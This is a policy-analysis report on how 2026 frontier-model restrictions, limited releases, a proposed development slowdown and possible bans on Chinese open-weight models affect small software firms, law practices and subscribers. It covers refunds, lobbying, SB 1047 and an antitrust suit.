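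Customers also had legal work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's note, advised them to:

- find every tool that might call either model, including tools set to adopt the newest model automatically;
- work out which employees, contractors and affiliates were foreign nationals with access, direct or indirect;
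- check client commitments, data rules and validation procedures before sending work to a substitute;
- keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it.

A large bank has staff to do this, but at the contract-review company the job would fall to the same few engineers who were retesting old leases on Opus.

Individual subscribers had trouble getting their money back, although the reports are limited and do not fully agree. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), people who upgraded between June 9 and 14 could reportedly get a partial refund if they cancelled by June 20, even though Anthropic's standard terms make most payments non-refundable. Tech Times describes complaints from users who had bought the most expensive plan to get Fable. Some said that Anthropic offered to refund only part of the price difference and did not let them return to their old plan. Anyone who had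 subscribed through Apple's App Store had to request a refund from Apple.

When Fable returned in July, it was also more awkward to use. The new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and sent the requests it blocked to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, at first only until July 7. Anthropic extended the deadline twice, the second time after it had passed, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* (2026). A business could not have budgeted for the model more than a week ahead.

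Nobody appears to have published a count of the firms affected or an estimate of their losses. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that describes how widely it was available. Probably few people depended on it, since it had been on sale for only three days. The damage would have been much greater if customers had been building on Fable for a year, or if the order had covered Opus as well.

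### Models released to a chosen few

Most customers have never had access to Mythos. Anthropic launched the first version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and gave it only to organisations selected for Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix security holes before attackers could use them. In early June Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). That is about one for every 2,000 business customers Anthropic counted in 2025.

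Anthropic describes the partners as trusted and their purpose as defensive cybersecurity, but a ten-person firm could not tell from that how to qualify. It is unclear whether any small firms got access. The partners Anthropic names in its June 30 post are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Starting with companies of that size is defensible because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every law practice that runs Windows, so small users benefit from a model they cannot use. But such fixes do not help a small security company compete with a larger one that is a partner. The benefit also depends on the partners keeping their access, and in June they lost it along with everybody else. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted by Bloomberg Government, said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt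 further reduced the dwindling time they had to prepare for attackers with similar tools.

When the Commerce Department eased the controls on June 26, it too gave access first to major American firms and government agencies, which Lutnick called "trusted partners" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). Fable, the model that small customers had been using, stayed off limits for four more days.

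Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). It is unclear who did the vetting, what standard they used, or whether a small firm could have applied. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

More models may launch this way. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, expects developers to focus on pleasing regulators rather than customers. If he is right, small customers will lose some of the little influence they have as buyers.

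### When the supplier cuts off a customer

Anthropic ended the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, without any government order, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler write that an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that might soon belong to a rival. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly at the time that the company had received less than five days' notice. The OpenAI deal later collapsed, another company bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product.

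Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a law that would bar a developer from cutting off a customer for competing with it, slowing down competitors' requests while speeding up its own applications, or using customers' data to copy their products. They compare frontier models to railways and telephone networks, which had to serve everyone without discrimination, and suggest that Congress or state legislatures could impose the same duty on developers. The EU's Digital Markets Act already has similar rules for large platforms, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.

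Ramzanali and Wheeler do not discuss objections, some of which are good. A railway was often the only line into town, whereas Windsurf could turn to OpenAI or Google. American competition law generally leaves even a dominant company free to choose its customers, partly because courts are bad at setting prices and terms. Computing capacity is limited, so some customers have to wait when demand is high. A customer that belongs to a competitor could also use the model's answers to train a competing model, which is called distillation. Developers also routinely close accounts for misuse, and they might become slower to act against dangerous users if every closure could lead to a discrimination claim.

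Most of these objections are to requiring equal prices and speeds. They are weaker against a narrower rule that a developer may not drop a customer merely for competing with it, and must give customers it drops reasons and time to switch. The objection about distillation is the hardest to answer, because a contract can forbid distillation but the developer may struggle to detect it. For small firms, much would depend on how a court interpreted "unjust". If it accepted volume discounts as just, the contract-review company would still pay more per token than its largest competitors.

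The rule would not have helped anyone in June, because Anthropic cut off all its customers equally. It also fits badly with limited releases like Glasswing, which deliberately discriminates between customers. The law would need an exception for safety, and a developer could then cite safety to keep its best model for its own applications. Someone outside the company would have to check whether safety was the real reason.

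### Notice, reasons, appeal and alternatives

| | June 2026 directive | Limited release | Windsurf cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to customers | A few hours at most | Not applicable, since nobody loses a model already in use | Under five days, according to Windsurf's chief executive |
| Reasons given | None in the letter; several from officials afterwards | Security, without detailed criteria for entry | A possible sale to a competitor |
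| Appeal | A lawsuit against the government | None obvious | Whatever the contract allowed, and public complaint |
| Alternatives left | Anthropic's older models and all its competitors' | Everything already on sale | Other developers' models |

In all three cases, customers had other models to use, which limited the damage more than any procedure did. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, points out that the June directive came without a transition period. Even a week would have let the contract-review company test Opus on its leases before having to rely on it.

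Customers' ability to appeal was the weakest point in each case. Legion had to hire lawyers to fight an order addressed to its supplier. Windsurf was well known enough for its complaint to make the news, but a ten-person company usually isn't. A firm left out of a limited release may have no decision to appeal, because nobody has formally refused it anything.

Large companies had quicker ways to be heard. Amazon's chief executive could call the Treasury Secretary. Within two days of the shutdown, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had written to Lutnick asking for the ban to end. Four House members, two from each party, then wrote to him on June 18. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), acknowledged that businesses had come to rely on these models and included twelve questions.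 They asked whether the developer had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but did not ask about notice or compensation for its customers.

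## Would a slowdown hurt small firms or protect them?

Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, a newsletter from The Information, that Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier development unsettled some of the startups that buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The call took no model off sale, so these customers were worrying about what might come later. Hornstein adds that the call alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks of AI. If some of those people are partners in law firms, the contract-review company may find its product harder to sell, even though its model works as well as before.

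The Chinese business commentary *阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026) argues that slower releases would benefit application companies by steadying their expectations, which would lead them to invest more and use more tokens. A slowdown could help some firms and hurt others, because a startup waiting for a better model and a company with a working product want different things from the next release.

### Products that need a better model

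Startups often design a product for the model they expect to have in six months. Suppose the contract-review company wants to sell an agent that negotiates a lease from first draft to signature in thirty steps. At 97% accuracy per step, the agent would finish only 40% of leases without an error, and few lawyers would pay for that. With a model that is 99.5% accurate per step, it would finish 86%. The company can write most of the code now but has to wait for the better model to sell the agent.

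A startup has to keep paying its staff during a slowdown. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives averages for a sample of nearly 95,000 young American startups: 11 employees, about $1.5 million a year in salaries, $686,000 in annual sales and $3.1 million raised from investors. Such a company spends about $68,000 a month more on salaries than it earns. Three months of delay, roughly what a series of 90-day waits might add over two years, would cost it about $200,000. A two-year halt would cost $1.6 million, more than half of the money it had raised. These figures are rough because the researchers have sales data for fewer than half of the startups, but such a company would probably close or change its plans long before a two-year halt ended.

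The argument is strongest for young companies that depend on investors' money and whose main product does not work yet. It is weak for a company that already sells something useful, and it hardly applies to the law practice, which buys finished tools.

### Products that a better model replaces

Fast progress can also hurt a company with a working product. The contract-review company, for example, wrote code to split long leases into sections and check every date twice only because older models made mistakes. A new model may make that code unnecessary, and a good enough one may let the lawyer upload the lease to ChatGPT and cancel the contract-review subscription. If new models came more slowly, the company would have longer to earn back what it spent on each version of its product.

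How much this protects a company depends on the software it has built around the model. This software, called a harness, gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and determines what happens next. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in the spring that the best agents need a model and harness designed together, which would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over companies that treat models as interchangeable. Thompson (2026) is less sure in *Frontier Overhangs*, after building a harness and finding it very difficult but possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that Microsoft uses one harness with models from several developers, including open-weight models.

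A slowdown would give smaller companies more time, but it would give the frontier developers more time too. Thompson believes the motive for pacing is safety but points out that it would also be convenient for those developers. Rapid improvement has opened several gaps in their businesses, which Thompson calls overhangs, and slower improvement would shrink them. Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, so it will not spend all of the extra time closing those gaps. Even so, a ten-person company would gain on Anthropic's application teams only if it used the time better than they did.

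A slowdown might protect a small firm that has something the AI developer lacks, such as thousands of leases corrected by experienced lawyers. It would give less protection to a company whose product is little more than a prompt and a web page, because a developer could copy that with its current models.

The law practice would benefit from a slowdown because its two lawyers need time to learn which clauses the tool misses and when to check its work, and a new model can make that knowledge out of date. They might reasonably prefer keeping a familiar tool for two years to getting a better one every four months.

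### Would prices rise?

Demand for existing models could keep growing during a pause, and developers have a limited number of chips to serve it. Anthropic had such a shortage in the spring of 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* quotes Amodei as saying in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen "something more like 80x". Anthropic limited how much subscribers on every plan could use Claude at the busiest times of the working week, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic and OpenAI Just Gave Us a Glimpse Into the Future*. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April that some of the company's heaviest users had also complained that Claude's performance had declined.

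So a shortage can make customers lose time as well as money. Peak-hour limits are especially awkward for the law practice, which works during office hours, while a software company can run some of its jobs overnight.

But this shortage came during very fast growth, with no pause in force. A halt to training would at first free chips for serving customers, as would a cap on research computing. A shortage would come only if developers then ordered fewer chips. A release gate would free very few chips, because developers could keep training while releases were held back.

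Competition also limits price rises. While Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits, OpenAI removed caps on its model to attract customers. In June, Advisor Perspectives (2026) published a commentary on a possible price war between the two, and Anthropic has since cut its prices. During a pause, no developer could win customers with a better model, so developers might compete harder on price, or they might settle for the customers they had. The outcome would probably depend on spare capacity, because cutting prices helps a developer with idle chips but not one that is already turning work away.

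A more likely harm is that prices would stop falling. Developers often lower the price of a given level of ability by releasing a small new model that does what a large old one did. A pause on all new models would stop this, but a pause on only the largest training runs might not. Companies that sell coding tools and agents would notice first, because they buy the most tokens for each dollar they earn. The law practice pays a fixed subscription, so its supplier would absorb the cost until its next price increase.

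### Whether the leaders keep their lead

*The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

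According to The Decoder, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April that only the companies that make models would have access to the strongest ones and everybody else would get smaller versions. Casado has a stake in the matter because he is on the board of Cursor, which buys models from Anthropic and competes with its coding tool. Anthropic already did a small version of what Casado fears when it launched Fable 5 in June and quietly reduced the model's performance for customers using it to build their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model.

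Parekh also compares how much computing each side uses. A 36-hour research run inside a developer might use 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices, while a $200 monthly plan used to its limit would provide about 3 million in the same time. This gap matters less than the gap in models, because any company with $1,250 can buy the extra tokens through an API but can't buy a model that isn't for sale.

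The Chinese commentary argues that front-runners ask for limits on the pace of development either because there is real danger ahead or because they want to make their lead permanent, and that both are probably true. It also predicts that Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside developers would work like a banking licence, helping Anthropic sell to hospitals and banks that want proof of supervision. Companies well behind the frontier would be exempt, so they would avoid the cost of evaluation but lack that proof. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) also treats the September call as mainly a commercial matter.

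Whether the leading developers extend their lead depends on which activity the rule restricts. A halt to training lets weaker rivals narrow the gap, as long as their own training stays below the limit. If the rule restricts only outside release, the leaders can keep advancing internally and their lead grows. Companies such as Cursor and Spellbook, which compete with their suppliers' applications, should therefore care more about whether a rule covers internal use than about how long it lasts.

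### Two studies of startups and generative AI

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) offers some evidence on how generative AI has affected young firms so far. It examines whether the technology led people to start more companies in the United States. It first measures each industry's exposure to generative AI, using Anthropic's data on what people asked Claude to do in December 2024. It combines scores for about 19,000 work tasks into scores for 923 occupations, then averages the occupations in each industry, weighted by employment. Computer programming scored high, as expected.

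They then compared startup formation in highly exposed and less exposed industries, before and after generative AI tools became public in the second half of 2022. This design is called difference-in-differences. If the gap between the two groups widens after the release, and nothing else would have widened it, they can attribute the change to AI. Startup formation rose by 20% in the highly exposed industries relative to the others. The effect was statistically significant from early 2023 and grew over time.

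The new companies had about 25% fewer employees than earlier ones, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7%. More of them started outside the usual technology centres, in places with little venture capital. Founders there probably have less money to fall back on if model prices rise.

Gupta and Qian's team studied existing startups, founded between 2018 and 2021. They estimated what share of each company's work generative AI could do, based on the jobs its employees held just before ChatGPT's release, and tracked employment through 2025. A company whose work was fully exposed cut employment by 8% relative to its earlier level, and the decline appeared within two quarters.

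Few startups, if any, are fully exposed. Average exposure was 31%, so if the effect is proportional, a typical startup lost about 2.5% of its jobs, or roughly one job for every four companies of average size. The cuts fell mainly on junior staff. The more exposed startups were more likely to raise venture capital. They also contributed 64% more code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, although the team could match only a fifth of its startups to accounts there.

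The two papers are compatible. Gupta and colleagues also found more new companies in exposed markets, but only 6% more, and the jobs at those companies roughly offset the jobs lost at existing startups. They studied startups of the kind that seek venture capital, while the 20% figure covers a much wider range of new businesses.

Both papers study what happened when generative AI arrived, so the 20% is not an estimate of how many startups a pause would prevent. A pause would leave existing models in place, and a founder who uses AI to write marketing copy and answer customers could still do so.

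The growth of the effect over time is more relevant, but it has at least two possible explanations. Founders may have gradually learned to use the tools, in which case a pause would do little harm, because they could keep learning with the models they had. Or the tools may have kept improving, in which case a pause would remove part of the cause of the growth. Both happened in the same years and industries, so the study cannot separate their effects.

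The exposure scores also describe the tasks workers do, not whether a company depends on one developer's model or how much it spends on an API. Because both studies compare more exposed firms or industries with less exposed ones, they would miss a cost that fell equally on all of them.

Bena and colleagues distinguish "AI-enabled" startups, which use AI to do ordinary work more cheaply, from "AI-native" startups, which sell something built on AI. AI-enabled startups have little to fear from a pause unless prices rise. AI-native startups stand to lose more if they are waiting for the next model, or to gain more if they fear its release.

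A better test would compare startups that had planned a product around a delayed model to similar startups that had not. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 might make this possible if the company published which customers got access and when.

### Chinese open-weight models as a substitute

If American developers had to stop releasing new models, their customers could turn to open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. Two Republican House committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, concluded in a joint report in November 2026 that American companies across the economy already widely use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

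Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, also uses Chinese models, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

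Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing for their models, so surveys of spending miss much of this use. The 95% share of API spending that goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore overstates how much American businesses depend on those three.

The two chairs want companies to use fewer Chinese models, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger but not how well the models work. This makes their evidence on performance more convincing. They had already acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that companies "from large technology firms to startups" might choose these models for their capabilities, cost and flexibility (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

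So substitutes exist for customer service, summaries and a good deal of coding, but the examples are all companies with strong engineering teams. The contract-review company has ten people and would probably rent an open-weight model from a hosting company such as Fireworks instead of running its own servers. That is about as easy as using any other API, but the company would still have to test the new model on its leases and persuade lawyers to trust a Chinese model with their clients' documents. Hosting the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, but the committee warns in its report that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

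Replacing a model can be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others more easily.

It is also uncertain how far open-weight models would catch up during a pause. According to the report, much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers could use this method to approach the best American models on sale, but would need their own research to pass them. Amodei's plan would make even catching up harder, because it combines pacing with limits on chip exports to China and action against distillation. The report also finds that Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from their models. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it may have to pay for the next version.

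### A ban on top of a pause

American companies are currently allowed to use Chinese models, though some government departments have banned them internally, according to a July CNBC report carried by Slashdot. The chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models to replace them, but they do not propose a general ban. A small software company with no government clients could keep using Chinese models, but one that sold to a federal contractor might have to switch.

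A wider ban would do much more damage during a pause than at another time. Customers would lose the cheapest alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while those companies could not release anything new. There might be no American replacement either. The report finds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance, so developers would have to train one. A pause limited to the most capable models might allow that, but a broader one would block it. Foreign competitors could keep using Chinese models as those models improved.

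The chairs compare the situation to the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about them in 2012, but American carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying because the equipment was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay to replace it. The comparison supports acting early, before more companies depend on the models. It also suggests that small firms would be among the most affected by a late ban, and they could not count on Congress to pay for replacing their software.

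### The cost to one firm

Suppose a software company has $2 million in annual revenue and spends $400,000 of it on API access to a frontier model. The figures below are invented, but they show which events would matter most.

| Event | Cost in the first year | Share of revenue | Cost in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new models, with the current one still on sale at the same price | $0 | 0% | $0 |
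| 30% rise in API prices | $120,000 | 6% | $120,000 |
| Forced move to another model | $116,000 | 5.8% | $0, if the replacement costs the same and the lost clients are replaced |

The freeze might save the company money at first. If it normally spends $16,000 of its engineers' time on each new version, and three arrive every year, it would save $48,000 a year. Its losses would come later and be harder to see, because they would be products it could not launch and price cuts it did not get. If API prices would otherwise have fallen by 30%, keeping them level would cost the company $120,000, the same as the price rise in the table.

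The forced move costs $116,000. Of this, $16,000 pays for 160 hours of engineering at $100 an hour, and $100,000 (5% of revenue) is lost when clients leave or demand refunds while the product works badly. Most of the cost therefore depends on how well the product works during the change. Anthropic's customers had a few hours' warning in June 2026. With enough warning to test a replacement, the company might lose only 1% of its revenue, which would reduce the total to $36,000.

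If the company makes a 10% profit, or $200,000, either the price rise or the forced move would take more than half of it in the first year. It could cover the price rise by charging its clients 6% more. That would be easier if its competitors used the same developer than if they had moved to open-weight models.

Now suppose the company has already moved to a Chinese open-weight model that costs $100,000 a year to run. A pause that raised frontier prices by 30% would cost it nothing. A ban on the Chinese model, without the price rise, would send it back to the frontier developer, at an extra $300,000 a year plus $116,000 for the move. With both, its annual model bill would rise from $100,000 to $520,000. Including the move, it would spend $536,000 more in the first year, or 27% of its revenue.

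## Who speaks for small firms and users now?

A company that could lose a quarter of its revenue to a restriction has good reason to lobby, if only for more warning. But thousands of companies may be in that position, and their number makes it harder for them to act together.

### Why thousands of customers organise less than three suppliers

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained the difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action*. When a group wins something that all its members share, those who did nothing get it too. Each member therefore does best by letting the others lobby, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody does.

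Suppose that 10,000 software companies would each save $80,000 if they had enough notice to test a replacement before losing a model. A campaign to win that notice would cost $1 million, or $100 per company, and save them $800 million in total if it succeeded. But if the chance of success rises steadily with the money raised, one company's $100 increases that chance by only 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $8 to that company. A company considering only its own finances would therefore not contribute. The law practice, which might lose a few hundred dollars and some afternoons, has even less reason to contribute.

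A frontier developer that expected the same rule to cost it $500 million would pay for a whole campaign by itself. If it wanted allies, it would need to call only two or three other companies.

In the dictionary article *collective action*, Olson (2008) says that a group can act if it is small or if it can offer "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. For example, American farm organisations deduct dues from members' rebates from farm cooperatives. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance, and some of them control who may practise.

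Members with a lot at stake may also carry the burden for everyone else, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". Something like this happened in June 2026, when executives from Adobe and other large companies lobbied against the ban on Fable, and the contract-review company got the model back without writing to anyone. But small firms can benefit from others' lobbying only when officials cannot grant the benefit selectively. Access to Mythos went to organisations on a list, and a small firm could not get onto it by relying on larger companies to lobby.

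The theory underestimates how much people will contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but people in laboratory experiments often contribute around half of what they have, although they give less as the rounds go on. Lobbying fits that pattern fairly well. Founders will sign an open letter, which takes five minutes, but they rarely pay a lawyer to track a rule for three years.

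### Small firms that organised anyway

American car dealers are the best counterexample, because they too were small businesses that depended on a few large suppliers. They formed a national association in 1917. In 1956 Congress gave them the right to sue a manufacturer that ended a franchise in bad faith, and every state now has laws that protect dealers.

Dealers had advantages that API customers lack. Each had most of its capital tied up in one manufacturer's brand, and nearly every legislator had several dealers in their district. The contract-review company can switch models, and its competitors may be in other countries. The dealers' success came partly at their customers' expense, since many of the same state laws stop manufacturers from selling cars directly to the public. A strong association of downstream businesses might likewise win protections that make AI tools more expensive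 for the law practice.

Software companies have also organised against a supplier. Epic Games, Spotify, Match Group and others founded the Coalition for App Fairness in 2020 to fight Apple's control of its App Store. Smaller developers joined, but large companies with a lot of money at stake started it, as Olson's theory would predict. In September 2026 Hornstein reported startup customers' worries about pacing, but those customers do not appear to have founded a similar group.

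The two lawyers are already organised, but for another purpose. Many states require lawyers to belong to the state bar, so it has no trouble collecting dues. It can advise members on using AI or comment on rules about client confidentiality. However, the Supreme Court has ruled that a compulsory bar may not spend objecting members' dues on political causes unrelated to regulating the profession. A campaign over the training of frontier models would probably count as such a cause.

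### Trade associations and who pays for them

Several organisations claim to represent small firms or users, but none has frontier AI customers as its main constituency.

| Organisation | Claimed constituency | Main source of money | Position on AI rules | Where its interests differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) | About 300,000 small businesses | Members' dues | Mostly concerned with the cost of differing state laws | Few members depend on a frontier model |
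| US Chamber of Commerce | Businesses of every size | Large companies | Prefers one national standard to many state laws | Its biggest funders include suppliers as well as customers |
| ACT, the App Association | Small software companies | Apple, for more than half | Responsibility shared along the supply chain | Apple's own business comes first in a conflict |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Startups, or "Little Tech" | Investors in its funds | Regulate harmful uses, not model development | It owns shares in developers and in their customers |
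| Frontier developers | Their users | Sales and investors | Divided, with Anthropic seeking stricter federal rules | They set the prices and terms that users complain about |

The NFIB has the best claim to speak for its members, because it polls them before taking positions and gives each business one vote. Following its members also makes it unlikely to spend much on frontier AI, because they include plumbers, restaurants and hardware shops, who care more about taxes and health insurance than about release gates.

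ACT is closer to the subject, since its members write software. It told Bloomberg in 2022 that more than half of its money came from Apple. It opposed a Senate bill to loosen Apple's control over app sales, while the Coalition for App Fairness supported the bill, and both groups said they were defending small developers. Apple's interests may conflict less with those of small developers on frontier models, because Apple uses Google's Gemini in Siri and is therefore a large downstream business itself. ACT could reasonably ask, on behalf of both Apple and the contract-review company, for notice before a withdrawal.

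### "Little Tech"

The venture firm a16z is the most visible of these spokesmen. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined "Little Tech" as startups, as opposed to large established technology companies, and wrote that the firm's political work was entirely devoted to defending startups. In the podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs presented the agenda as an answer to who speaks up for startups in Washington.

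Venture-backed startups are a narrow constituency. In its recommendations for a national AI plan, a16z counted more than 5,000 new American AI startups funded between 2013 and 2023, while Anthropic alone had some 300,000 business customers in 2025. The groups overlap and the dates differ, but most businesses that pay for a frontier model are clearly not venture-backed startups.

a16z's central position is that the law should govern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. In *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*, the firm justifies this by arguing that rules on models would harm startups. It does accept some rules for developers. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also from a16z, includes a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

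The preference for rules on use makes sense for a startup that trains models. It is less clearly good for the contract-review company, because a rule on training would affect it only through its supplier, while a rule on using AI in legal work would bind it directly, and it would need someone to handle the paperwork. a16z could reply that it wants to punish harmful uses, many of which are already illegal, and that an honest company has little to fear. That would be true of rules against fraud, but less true of rules on bias or professional advice, where an honest company can still spend a lot proving that it complies.

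News coverage sometimes blurs the same distinction. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' fears that a slowdown would entrench the leading developers just as others were trying to catch up. Those others are rival model-makers. The contract-review company is not trying to catch up with Anthropic, and may not care who leads as long as somebody sells it a good model cheaply.

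Critics have mostly attacked the firm's motives. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that a16z spends money on politics to promote its investments in cryptocurrency and AI. The technology writer Mike Masnick points out that Marc Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, a very large company. The firm is open about much of this. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission a16z made to the government, discloses investments in numerous AI developers.

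a16z profits when startups do well, so it has a reason to represent their interests accurately, but it has a conflict when a startup and its supplier want different things. It has invested in both OpenAI and Cursor, so an increase in model prices helps the first investment and hurts the second. a16z and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman are also among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. A group with those donors is unlikely to campaign for a law that stops AI developers from cutting off their customers.

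Investors and founders also bear risk differently. A founder has only one company, while a venture fund can do well if one company in twenty becomes enormous and the rest fail. The fund may therefore prefer rapid progress at the frontier even if each new model destroys several companies it has backed.

### The startup campaign against SB 1047

Startups played a prominent part in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California frontier AI bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Its thresholds were so high that it would have covered hardly any startups. More than a hundred startups still signed a letter against it organised by Y Combinator, and a16z ran its own campaign against the bill.

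Opponents made some poor arguments. They warned that founders could go to prison, but the provision concerned lying to the state under oath. Wiener publicly accused Y Combinator and a16z of spreading inaccurate claims, and the legislature later removed the criminal penalty anyway.

Their argument about open-weight models was much better. If developers were held responsible for what strangers did with downloaded models, they might stop publishing their weights, and startups would lose models they could use for free. Downstream businesses have reason to fear indirect effects like this, and Wiener took the concern seriously. Amendments clarified that developers did not need to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and limited when a company that modified someone else's model would become responsible for it.

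The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. It is hard to say how much the startups contributed to the veto, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, that objection supports regulating more companies, which the startups did not want.

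The campaign did not represent every downstream business, either. Simon Last, a co-founder of Notion, whose note-taking software uses other companies' models, wrote a newspaper article supporting the bill. A company like Notion has to answer to its own clients when a model causes problems, but it cannot inspect the model's training. Safety rules for its suppliers could give it less to worry about.

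The startups overcame Olson's collective action problem because Y Combinator organised them. It had staff, a mailing list and the attention of founders who rely on it for money and introductions. Law practices and freelance translators had no equivalent organiser and hardly featured in the debate.

### Four subscribers go to court

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

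The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. They say this breaches section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, and they ask for an injunction, a jury trial and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

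The complaint relies on executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The first is Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, which the heads of the other three companies endorsed the same day. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI then said the company would not wait for one. A day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

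The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that one company may slow down on its own, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Fortune reports that they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements govern its safety.

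A 1978 Supreme Court decision gives the subscribers some support. The Court struck down a rule by which professional engineers refused to compete on price, and rejected their defence that competition would endanger public safety. But the subscribers must first prove an agreement, and praising a rival's essay does not amount to agreeing to hold back a product. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is better evidence, depending on what the work was. The subscribers must also prove harm, which is difficult because OpenAI has released a new flagship model since they sued.

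The proposal is for a class action because each subscriber would lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly plan 10% less valuable for six months, each subscriber would lose $12, or $36 once damages were tripled. With ten million subscribers, the claim would be worth $360 million. The lawyers could take a share, which avoids Olson's problem by paying the organiser instead of the members.

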